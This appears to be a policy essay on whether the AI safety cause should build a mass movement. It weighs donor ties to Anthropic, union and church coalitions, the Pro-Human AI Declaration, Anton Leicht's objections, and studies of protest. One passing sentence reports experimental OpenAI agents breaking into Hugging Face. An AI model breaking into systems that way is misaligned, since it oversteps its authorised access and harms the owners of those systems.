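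Concern for the welfare of AI systems also doesn't obviously serve the companies. If Claude had a right to refuse work, Anthropic's product would be less profitable. People who hold these beliefs may be wrong or even dangerous, but that doesn't mean the industry controls them.

Hendrycks has himself advised an AI company, Elon Musk's xAI, but says he holds no shares in it and takes a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*. These terms address the financial conflict, but not the influence of working alongside people he may need to criticise.

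### Insiders and critics

EA's defenders say that people on good terms with the AI companies can change how the companies behave. Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI before becoming a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, makes this case in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the EA Forum. He credits most of the concrete progress to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples include the companies' safety policies, the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI law, and export controls on chips.

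The list is impressive, but only the company policies clearly required allies inside the companies. People working in or with governments could have achieved the rest without anyone in EA taking a job at Anthropic. The policies also have limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve itself.

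Scott Alexander, a blogger well known among rationalists, answers a cruder accusation, that companies invented the danger to promote their products or keep out competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Alexander adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. His argument is convincing, but it doesn't answer Elmore, who agrees that the danger is real and thinks EA is too gentle with the people causing it.

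A better reply to her is that EA and neighbouring communities produce many of Anthropic's harshest critics. Elmore came out of EA. Jacob Coxon, whom Goertzel calls a product of EA's network, gave up unvested shares to denounce the company. When a draft AI bill leaked from Anthropic in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. These people show that EA's circles tolerate dissent, but not that dissenters get funded or promoted, and Elmore says she gave up waiting for EA to change.

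Many other good causes also depend on a few rich people. Michael Bloomberg, for example, has paid for much of the world's campaigning against smoking. But he made his fortune in financial information, so a fall in tobacco shares wouldn't hurt the campaigners. AI safety's dependence on a few donors would worry people much less if those donors had made their money outside AI.

### Would the same donors make a new movement any freer?

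A new movement could escape some of these ties quickly. It could hire organisers who have never wanted to work at an AI company and don't live with anyone who works at one. Its members could believe firmly that humans should stay in charge. But if its money came from Coefficient Giving or Anthropic's employees, its budget would depend on the same funding decisions and share prices as EA's.

It might also look worse, because people would expect a new movement to be independent. Humans First, a campaign group that says it gives ordinary Americans a voice on AI, has already been accused of not being independent. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack from the right, alleges that effective altruists founded the group and left their names off its website. If that is true, its supporters may still be sincere, but they would have reason to feel misled.

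Advocacy groups can also get money directly from AI companies. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. The test of the group's independence is whether it campaigns for a safety bill that would help the public but hurt Anthropic. One clear case would be stronger evidence than any number of assurances.

Having several large donors is better than having one. Pollard quotes the head of a wild animal charity as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on a single funder. For AI safety, this helps only if the new donors' wealth doesn't depend on the same company. Ten people with fortunes in Anthropic shares may disagree about which groups to fund, but if the share price falls, they will all have less to give at the same time.

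Small donations would do more to make a movement independent, but they have to come from many people. The hypothetical group above would need 30,000 members paying $50 a year to replace all its other income, about six times the number of people the Centre for Effective Altruism counts as committed to EA. Trade unions and churches already raise money this way.

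## Can unions, churches and other established movements carry the cause?

An established organisation could bring more than dues to AI safety. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million members, with local branches, elected officers and lobbyists already in place. If it persuaded one member in a hundred to write to Congress about AI, Congress would receive about 18,000 letters, from nearly four times as many people as the Centre for Effective Altruism counts as committed to effective altruism. But teachers joined the union for their pay and their schools, so somebody would have to convince them, or at least their leaders, that preventing an AI catastrophe is the union's business.

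### How a new issue gets in

Movements seldom grow by winning over strangers one at a time, the sociologist Anthony Oberschall argued in *Social Conflict and Social Movements* (1973). They grow by bloc recruitment, in which whole groups join at once, with their leaders and their habit of meeting. Black churches in the American South are the usual example. When the ministers of Montgomery, Alabama, backed the bus boycott of 1955, they brought congregations, halls and collection plates with them. (Bloc recruitment is also much faster, which matters to people with short timelines.)

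The backing of a union or church is only worth having if its leaders can get members to act. The Montgomery ministers announced the bus boycott on a Sunday and could see on Monday who had stayed off the buses. A union president's signature on an open letter doesn't show that members will act, since the president can sign without any of them hearing about it.

Leaders also need a reason that their members will recognise. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, described four ways of restating a cause so that it fits what a group already believes:

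- Bridging connects people who think alike but have had no contact. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, quotes Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, on her union and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology: "We've been on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it."
- Amplification appeals to a value that the group already holds, such as a parent's duty to protect a child.
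- Extension widens the campaign's own aims to include those of the people it wants. FLI did this in May 2026 when it signed a labour-led letter to Congress, Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).
- Transformation asks people to see the world differently, for example by persuading a congregation that a machine could end humanity.

Bridging to a movement whose members already share the campaign's concerns takes little effort, but transforming members' views is hard. Extending the campaign to include a movement's own concerns is tempting because it usually wins support, but it leaves the campaign with more aims than it started with.

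In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers for the causes that human rights and disarmament groups take up. Once one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups follow. An issue that they all decline can be neglected for years, however many people it affects. The gatekeepers consider whether a cause fits their existing work, whether they could win, and who is asking them to take it up. In American labour, the obvious gatekeeper is the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions.

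### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision went through a process much like the one Carpenter describes. In September 2009 the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted to ban these weapons, nuclear-armed robots and robot weapons in space, and to limit remotely piloted armed robots. For three years they had expertise but little else. Many people in the large disarmament organisations thought the subject sounded like science fiction.

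Human Rights Watch took up the issue of killer robots in 2012. That November it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, and in April 2013 it joined other groups in London to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch had already campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs because they kill civilians indiscriminately, so it asked whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, as the laws of war require. Carpenter describes this change of focus as a move from "Stop the robot wars!" to "Ban killer robots". Most of the founders' wider programme was dropped in the process.

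In return they got access. In May 2013 a UN investigator called for a moratorium. In November, seven months after the campaign's launch, the states in the UN's convention on inhumane weapons agreed to hold talks. The academics had achieved nothing comparable alone, but the timing also helped, because drones were in the news and the Pentagon had just issued its first policy on autonomous weapons. The campaign grew to more than 250 organisations. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks.

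The campaign had not won a treaty by the end of 2025. The convention works by consensus, so any military power that wants these weapons can block a ban. Nguyen reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon was quarrelling with Anthropic over whether it could use the company's AI in lethal weapons without human oversight.

Unions may do better than disarmament groups because they can hurt employers by striking. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for nearly four months in 2023 and won rules on digital copies of performers. Those rules gave actors power over how studios use AI, but not over what AI companies build.

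### Who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has made the most deliberate attempt to recruit whole groups at once. Its co-founder Max Tegmark spent months courting leaders outside the field. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the programme for the meeting that followed, lists among FLI's staff a moral theologian who works with religious groups and an organiser who works with unions. About 90 people met in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry, because its staff had noticed that companies tend to dominate meetings they attend.

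The result, published on 4 March, was a declaration with 33 principles. Nguyen reports that even the least popular position had the approval of 94% of those attending. The organisations that endorsed it include:

| Kind of group | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| Labour | AFT, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
| Religious | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
| Family and parents | Institute for Family Studies, Parents RISE!, Blessed Mother Family Foundation |
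| Progressive | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Common Cause |
| AI safety | FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI, Evitable |

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as individuals. FLI at first named the AFL-CIO as a signatory, then corrected this because only the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, a separate body, had signed. In Carpenter's terms, the AFL-CIO was a gatekeeper that had not yet adopted the issue. No church denomination is among the 42 organisations whose logos appear at the top of the declaration's website.

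Seven of the principles are about keeping humans in charge. One would prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Another rules out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist being shut down. Other principles concern monopolies, children, privacy and criminal penalties for executives. But in the text circulated at the meeting, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a union that signed could still support a bill that left superintelligence out.

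The principles poll well. In FLI's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) reports that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people seem likely to disagree with that, and the question didn't cover what they would give up for it.

### Have the members done more than sign?

Most of the known spending is FLI's own. Hardin describes an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, FLI can't support candidates. The clearest case of a member using its own list is Ekō's petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Ekō, an online campaigning group, claims 23 million members. Another version of the petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, sets a target of one million signatures, which would be about 4% of Ekō's list if all the signatures came from it.

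Union leaders have contributed their time and public support. Weingarten helped draft the declaration, and on 15 September she and Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, appeared at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) describes the assembly's purpose as persuading Congress to act faster. Shuler's appearance suggests that the federation had moved closer to the cause since March.

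None of this is the same as sending members to knock on doors, which unions certainly can do. Gruenberg (2026), in *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles*, reports that the AFL-CIO planned to put 50,000 "election protectors" into the field for the midterms, but to protect the election rather than campaign on AI. A union that paid for its own AI campaign, or told its branches to question candidates about superintelligence, would be better evidence of an active bloc.

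The similarly named Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body that launched on the day of the Assembly with more than 50 member organisations. Its founders include Frank McCourt, who started the technology non-profit Project Liberty, and FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre. It lists five organisations on its steering committee: FLI, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and the Canadian research institute Mila. None is a union or a religious body. Project Liberty's announcement of the coalition, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), describes members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and "movement-building".

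The coalition plans to coordinate policy, test messages and design safer AI systems. This is useful work for people who already have jobs in the field, but it can't bring out crowds to protest. Estimates of AI safety's popular support should not add the coalition's members to the declaration's endorsers, since FLI and Project Liberty are behind both.

### What the partners want

| Group | Main demand | How it could help prevent catastrophe | Where it could conflict |
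|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Protect jobs and give workers a say | Slows the spread of AI at work | Some unions gain from the AI boom |
| Religious groups | Protect human dignity | Supports human control of AI | May oppose any study of rights for AI |
| Parents' groups | Protect children from harmful chatbots | Builds support for testing and liability | A law about chatbots can ignore other systems |
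| Populist right | Curb the tech billionaires | Backs government checks on powerful models | Nationalism makes an agreement with China harder |
| Progressive left | Share AI's profits and power | Backs limits on superintelligence | Voters who get a share of the profits may want more of them |

Labour is the most divided of these groups. Shuler considers AI the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), an analysis in the Swedish labour magazine Arbetsvärlden. Yet *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) points out that many unions see reasons to back the industry. Electricians and builders, for example, get work from data centres. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some leaders who have embraced AI face resistance from their own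 members.

A union can press for AI safety while working with AI companies, as the AFT does. Weingarten wants politicians to make safety as important as innovation, but in July 2025 her union announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has since agreed with Microsoft on standards for protecting students' data and telling teachers more about the technology. A union that negotiates with AI companies can win protections for its members, but it isn't obviously more independent of those companies than EA is.

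Religious groups have fewer such ties, and their concern for human dignity fits well with human control of AI. San Francisco's Catholic archbishop and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals were both due to speak at the Assembly. The most likely disagreement is over digital minds. Under one principle in the declaration, AI systems should not have legal personhood, and developers should not build systems that deserve it. Koehler and MacAskill want people to keep asking whether AI systems should have rights, but a movement that signs the declaration has largely committed itself to the view that they should not.

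*Bernie Sanders to Join Forces With Steve Bannon and Anthropic Researcher* (Wright, 2026) reports that on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence and for a public fund that would pay Americans a yearly share of AI's profits. The ban is close to what PauseAI wants. The fund would be popular, but it would give every taxpayer a small version of the conflict of interest that AI safety's donors have.

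Sharing a stage also hurts each side's standing with some of its own supporters. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) denounced Sanders and the union leaders for joining the "fascist right", meaning Bannon and Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Few union members read that site, but many will dislike Bannon. But an alliance across parties makes it harder for either party to treat AI safety as the other's cause.

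### AI ethics and AI safety

FLI had annoyed some of its natural allies before. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination by existing systems, protested that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected the damage the industry was already doing.

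*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the grievances between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers complained that AI safety belonged to affluent, secular white men, and that it drew money and officials' attention away from people AI was already hurting. Some had suffered professionally for raising those harms, often at companies that later professed concern about extinction. Safety researchers complained that critics called their fears a fetish or a religion without answering them. They compared working only on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

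Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about facts. Safety researchers think somebody will eventually build AI agents that people can't control, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Being polite won't resolve the disagreement, because if the danger is negligible, any money spent on it is wasted. The two groups also tend to differ in values, since one gives more weight to the greatest number and the other to the worst off.

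But the two sides agree that companies neglect their responsibilities and that governments should regulate them, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues advise against sorting everyone into two camps and point to the value of "surprising validators", people whose support for the other side is unexpected. Among the declaration's supporters, a good example is Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a leading centre of research on AI's social harms. An adviser sent to New Orleans by the campaign group Demand Progress said the tension between the two camps was bad for both.

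People in AI ethics had been building alliances too. In July 2025 AI Now helped launch a "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose the Trump administration's plan for AI. AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* reports that more than 90 organisations backed the People's plan, including unions, environmental justice groups and consumer advocates. Two of the backers, Ekō and the Economic Security Project, later endorsed FLI's declaration. So some organisations now work with both camps, but the debate was still divided into factions in September 2026, when NPR published a guide to them, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026).

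### Do partners push out the original aim?

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a broad popular movement to drop existential risk. He told Transformer that popular issues, such as data centres and children's safety, don't necessarily make good policy. A campaign that adopts everybody's complaints becomes an "omnicause", and when Congress trims a bill, it cuts the least popular demand first. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

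Alex McCoy, who led work with the left at the campaign group Humans First, draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. He argues that if few voters put extinction first, AI safety needs partners to get it onto the political agenda at all. He calls lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children "symptoms" of the deeper problem of a few unaccountable people gathering enormous power.

Humans First shows that partners can take over a project without abandoning its purpose. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. In March 2026 it brought conservatives and progressives together in a New York church hall. A month later it became a group for "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, who said the two sides' vocabulary and ways of working were too different.

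The founders' plan for a movement of both left and right had failed, and they lost half their coalition and most of their control. But they kept their main demand. In May the group published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists asked him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. That request is much more relevant to preventing a catastrophe than a complaint about electricity bills. The group also pursued more everyday aims. Spitfire News reports that its members had pressed the speaker of Florida's House to pass a bill restricting children's use of companion chatbots.

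Whether present harms and catastrophic risks can share remedies depends on how the law is written. The declaration calls for chatbots to be tested before release, as drugs are, to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts. An agency that ran those tests could also check whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But it would need different experts for that, and a chatbot could pass every test for harm to children and still be very good at hacking. A rule that applied only at release would also not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were experimental.

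Liability has a similar gap. If companies had to pay families harmed by their chatbots, they would take more care, and some of that care would carry over to larger dangers. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company would expect to pay at most 1% of its value, or $10 billion, so liability would give it far too little reason to stop. Labels on AI-generated content, which the declaration also demands, would do even less to prevent such a disaster.

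A joint campaign would do better to seek approval requirements for powerful models, inspectors with access to the companies' laboratories, and protection for whistleblowers. Parents, unions and AI safety groups could each want these for their own reasons, provided the law covered systems used inside the companies as well as products on sale.

The partners would also have to refuse separate deals. A senator might offer parents a strong child-safety law if they accept a weak law on everything else. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. The declaration doesn't require its other signatories to refuse such deals. To find out how much its allies' support is worth, an AI safety group could ask each of them to promise, before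 the bargaining starts, not to back a bill without controls on the most dangerous systems.

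## Would a mass movement do more good than harm?

Anton Leicht, who expects a broad coalition to drop the issue of existential risk, thinks AI safety should not build a popular movement at all. *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, which he published in September 2025, urged the field's funders to dissociate themselves from such efforts. By building a movement, he meant deliberately turning AI safety into a public issue and organising the people who care about it to pressure politicians. His objections do not depend on how long the movement would take to grow.

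### Leicht's objections

A movement needs a demand that its members can remember. Once they have campaigned for it, they tend to see any change as a betrayal. But useful AI policy changes with the technology. Leicht says that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁵ calculations, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. The field had by then fallen back on milder measures such as transparency rules, but he doubts that these could rally anyone.

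It is also hard to tell whether an AI safety movement is succeeding, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so when they move on from seat belts to speed limits, everyone can see whether the new demand works. Some apparent victories for AI safety may even make things worse. For example, a company that stops releasing its best models may go on using them internally, where outsiders know less about what the models do.

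Leicht argues that leaders who can't show their followers what to ask for next will lose them to people with simpler demands, such as anti-corporate or environmental campaigners. Politicians could also satisfy a vague wish for "AI regulation" with a law that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

He also worries that opponents could blame AI safety researchers for whatever protesters did. He accepts research suggesting that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when the public can tell them apart, which would be harder in AI safety because the same few donors would probably fund both.

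Leicht's last objection is that funded organising would make genuine public concern look fake. He thinks a politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about what their anger suggests about everybody else. When 99 senators voted in 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, he thinks it mattered that the opposition looked spontaneous.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that voters strongly oppose a bill. If they do, there is a 60% chance of a flood of letters; if they don't, the chance is 10%. After a flood, the senator should raise the estimate of strong opposition to 72%:

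(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

Now suppose a funded group can produce a flood half the time, whatever voters think. The chance of a flood becomes 80% if voters strongly oppose the bill and 55% if they don't. After a flood, the senator's estimate rises only to 38%, so people who would have written anyway lose much of their influence.

Leicht would prefer a mix of narrow groups that each speak for particular people, such as artists worried about copyright. He sees Encode AI as a model for this approach because it combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

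### Has he changed his mind?

Leicht has narrowed his argument. When John Sherman, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, accused him of wanting to keep the public out, Leicht replied that he opposed "building and incubating" public involvement as a strategy, but had no objection to people getting involved on their own.

In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Leicht thinks half a pause in AI development could be worse than none, unlike half of a carbon cut, which climate campaigners can welcome. He reasons that if only the United States stopped, chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no say. A real pause would need an international treaty, but he expects politicians to pass the easy domestic part before an election and put off the rest.

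A month later, Leicht conceded in *Seductive Salience* that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, can't pass without strong public interest. He also thinks public anger is effective at blocking bills, since people who agree on nothing else can all oppose a bill. He would still keep public attention off international treaties and safety rules for the most advanced models, because he thinks a crude version of either could do harm. His newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, listed no retraction up to June 2026.

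Leicht also conceded that companies that refuse every compromise give safety advocates a good reason to rouse the public, and he urged the companies to make a deal first. His own plan therefore depends on outside pressure, because companies will compromise only if they believe the public might otherwise force something worse on them. Leicht expects AI to become a major public issue without help from advocates, while his opponents think someone has to organise the public pressure.

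### The case for outside pressure

Private influence can disappear when the people in office change. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with contributing to President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then cancelled the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. California's governor vetoed even SB 1047, a modest bill that would have required safety plans, yearly audits, whistleblower protections and a way to shut models down. Supporters of a movement conclude that the industry won't accept a proposal just because it is moderate.

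Companies can also outspend experts. Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates who favour the AI industry, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. However, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that funds supporting AI safety had become a major force. Safety advocates are therefore at less of a financial disadvantage than they were, although their donors could stop giving as easily as the industry's did. Hashim and Irwin also describe an electorate that wants regulation. This supports both sides of the argument, because it suggests that public opinion can beat money, but also that public support already existed, as Leicht says.

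Politicians need that support most when a law would be expensive. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, so even the friendlier companies will fight it. The writer, who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises the group Guardrails Alliance, sees this as the same fight against corporate power that unions and the populist left have always fought. The argument about profits probably holds for a pause, but less obviously for audits, which cost little compared with training a large model.

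A public demand may also change what moderates can ask for. A senator who proposes compulsory testing may seem extreme if nobody is asking for more, but looks like a compromiser if thousands of people are calling for a pause.

Sherman objects on moral grounds. He told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who talks about the greatest risk to other people's families. Leicht admits that this democratic objection troubles him, but he thinks elected representatives should have some time to work on the problem quietly before voters judge them on the results. Much of government works that way, but voters would have no chance to judge a decision that killed them.

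The arguments line up roughly like this:

| Objection | Reply | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful demands keep changing | Movements change their demands too | Yes, by following what movements ask for |
| Nobody can see success | Campaigners can count laws and inspections | Partly, since these may not reduce the risk |
| Other causes will take over | Congress will act anyway and ignore whoever is absent | Yes, by comparing the bills |
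| Protesters discredit experts | Radicals make moderates look reasonable | Yes, by experiment |
| Funding taints genuine concern | A vote counts, whoever inspired it | Yes, by studying how officials react |
| The public will demand bad policy | People have a right to a say in risks to their lives | Only partly, because it is also about values |

### Can a movement keep its aim?

Leicht's example of a movement that couldn't change its demand was the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. A reader replied that the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, who now says elites thwarted Brexit. The reader thought this strengthened Leicht's worry about bad policy, since a pause movement could also keep enlarging its goals and blaming elites for every failure.

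A movement can avoid some of this by leaving the details to others. People who campaign for clean air don't need to agree on the permitted level of each pollutant. An AI movement could demand that no company build a more powerful system until independent inspectors approve it, and let a regulator decide how to measure power. That demand would have made sense in 2023 and still does, although the regulator could easily approve systems it should have stopped.

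There is better evidence that other causes take over. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes traditional AI safety as "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind such proposals. It criticises the bill for not defining "safe" or discussing how to reach an international treaty. But safety advocates did get something. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* points out that the bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, including against existential risk. Leicht fears that Congress would drop such clauses in the final bargaining. The bill had almost no chance of passing, so it can't show whether he is right.

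Alex McCoy, then of Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that turn up will shape the result. His argument seems more convincing now than when Leicht first wrote. *AI populism's warning shots* said in April 2026 that AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue, and that caring about AI no longer went with knowing much about it. If other groups are going to bring AI into mass politics, safety advocates won't keep crude ideas out of the debate by staying out of it themselves.

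### Do radicals help moderates?

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect a radical group has on support for moderate groups in the same movement. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), Haines found a positive effect in donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. But donations can't show whether the radical tactics or the growth in support came first. Radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning the public's support.

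*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims, and whether it held peaceful marches or used tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property.

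| | After peaceful tactics | After radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both the gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had not, the first would support the moderates more about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained.

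Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This matters for AI because PauseAI makes a radical demand but doesn't allow its members to break the law. On this evidence, a peaceful campaign for a pause would neither discredit moderate experts, as Leicht fears, nor make them more popular, as his opponents hope. The experiments didn't test whether a radical demand makes politicians more willing to accept a moderate one.

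*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from two studies that used fake newspaper articles about environmental protests. Among 485 people in Britain, adding a violent group increased support for the peaceful one. Among 455 Americans, the violent group lost support by comparison, but the peaceful one did not clearly gain. With only about 150 people in each condition, each study had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as Simpson's, so the inconsistency isn't surprising.

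Dasch and colleagues also review studies of real events, some of which found harm. Green parties won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the protests against austerity. After violent civil rights protests in the United States, public debate shifted towards "social control" and more white people voted Republican.

Simpson's participants read about the radical and moderate groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to see. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were one. Leicht expects this to happen in AI safety. Nobody seems to have tested the warning by telling people that the radicals and the moderates share a donor.

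However, opponents can attack moderates without protesters to point to. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR, a testing organisation that stages no blockades, as part of a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts".

### What protest does to the cause

Disruptive protest generally makes the protesters unpopular, but the evidence is less clear on whether it also harms their cause. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people identified less with a cause after learning of harmful or highly disruptive protests. They call this the "activist's dilemma" because the actions that attract attention also put people off.

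Two later studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain, compared a peaceful rally with a protest in which activists blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that the extreme tactics damaged the activists' image, but that the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for climate action.

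Any damage may also be temporary. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that opinion worsened after activists disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race, but recovered within six months. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* measured how people in Britain responded to a single article, and found weak effects. It also notes that public attitudes to the environment had worsened over the same period, so whatever the protests achieved was not enough to prevent this.

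A protest can change policy even if people dislike it. Insulate Britain blocked major roads, annoyed the public and said it had failed. But Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credits it with making home insulation a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups then won real changes. Soaring gas prices surely helped them too.

No published experiment seems to have tested a protest about AI. The closest is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which presented people in several countries with competing political arguments about AI, automation and the economy. The arguments shifted people's policy preferences in the intended direction, but made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. This suggests that a good argument may not be enough to bring people out to protest, but also that political argument about AI need not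 push people to extremes. People are more likely to act on an invitation from a friend than on an argument on a screen, so a real movement might well do better.

Violence could do far more damage than an unpopular march. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect. The comparison is reasonable, but an open movement can't screen everyone who joins, and a single murder could discredit AI safety more than years of peaceful marches could help it.

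### Funded campaigns and real anger

Leicht was right that opponents would allege astroturfing. By September 2026, social media accounts were accusing people who warned about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, 2026) agrees that well-funded groups are trying to spread these warnings, but finds that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusations for their own reasons. Each side can therefore accuse the other of faking public opinion.

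Leicht's alternative doesn't escape the problem either, as the *Stanford Review*'s attack on Encode AI over its donors showed.

Politicians also have better evidence of public opinion than the letters they receive. An NBC News poll found that American voters' net opinion of AI was even worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states that oppose data centres, and says local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. No AI safety donor could easily fake this evidence. In the senator example, an independent poll would restore most of the confidence that the funded letters had destroyed. But most of the people opposing data centres are worried about water and electricity bills, so a group that presented them as supporters of a pause would mislead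 the senator.

### Is AI regulation becoming a party issue?

Climate campaigners built a mass movement in the United States, and their issue came to divide the parties. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that AI safety must avoid such a divide "at all costs".

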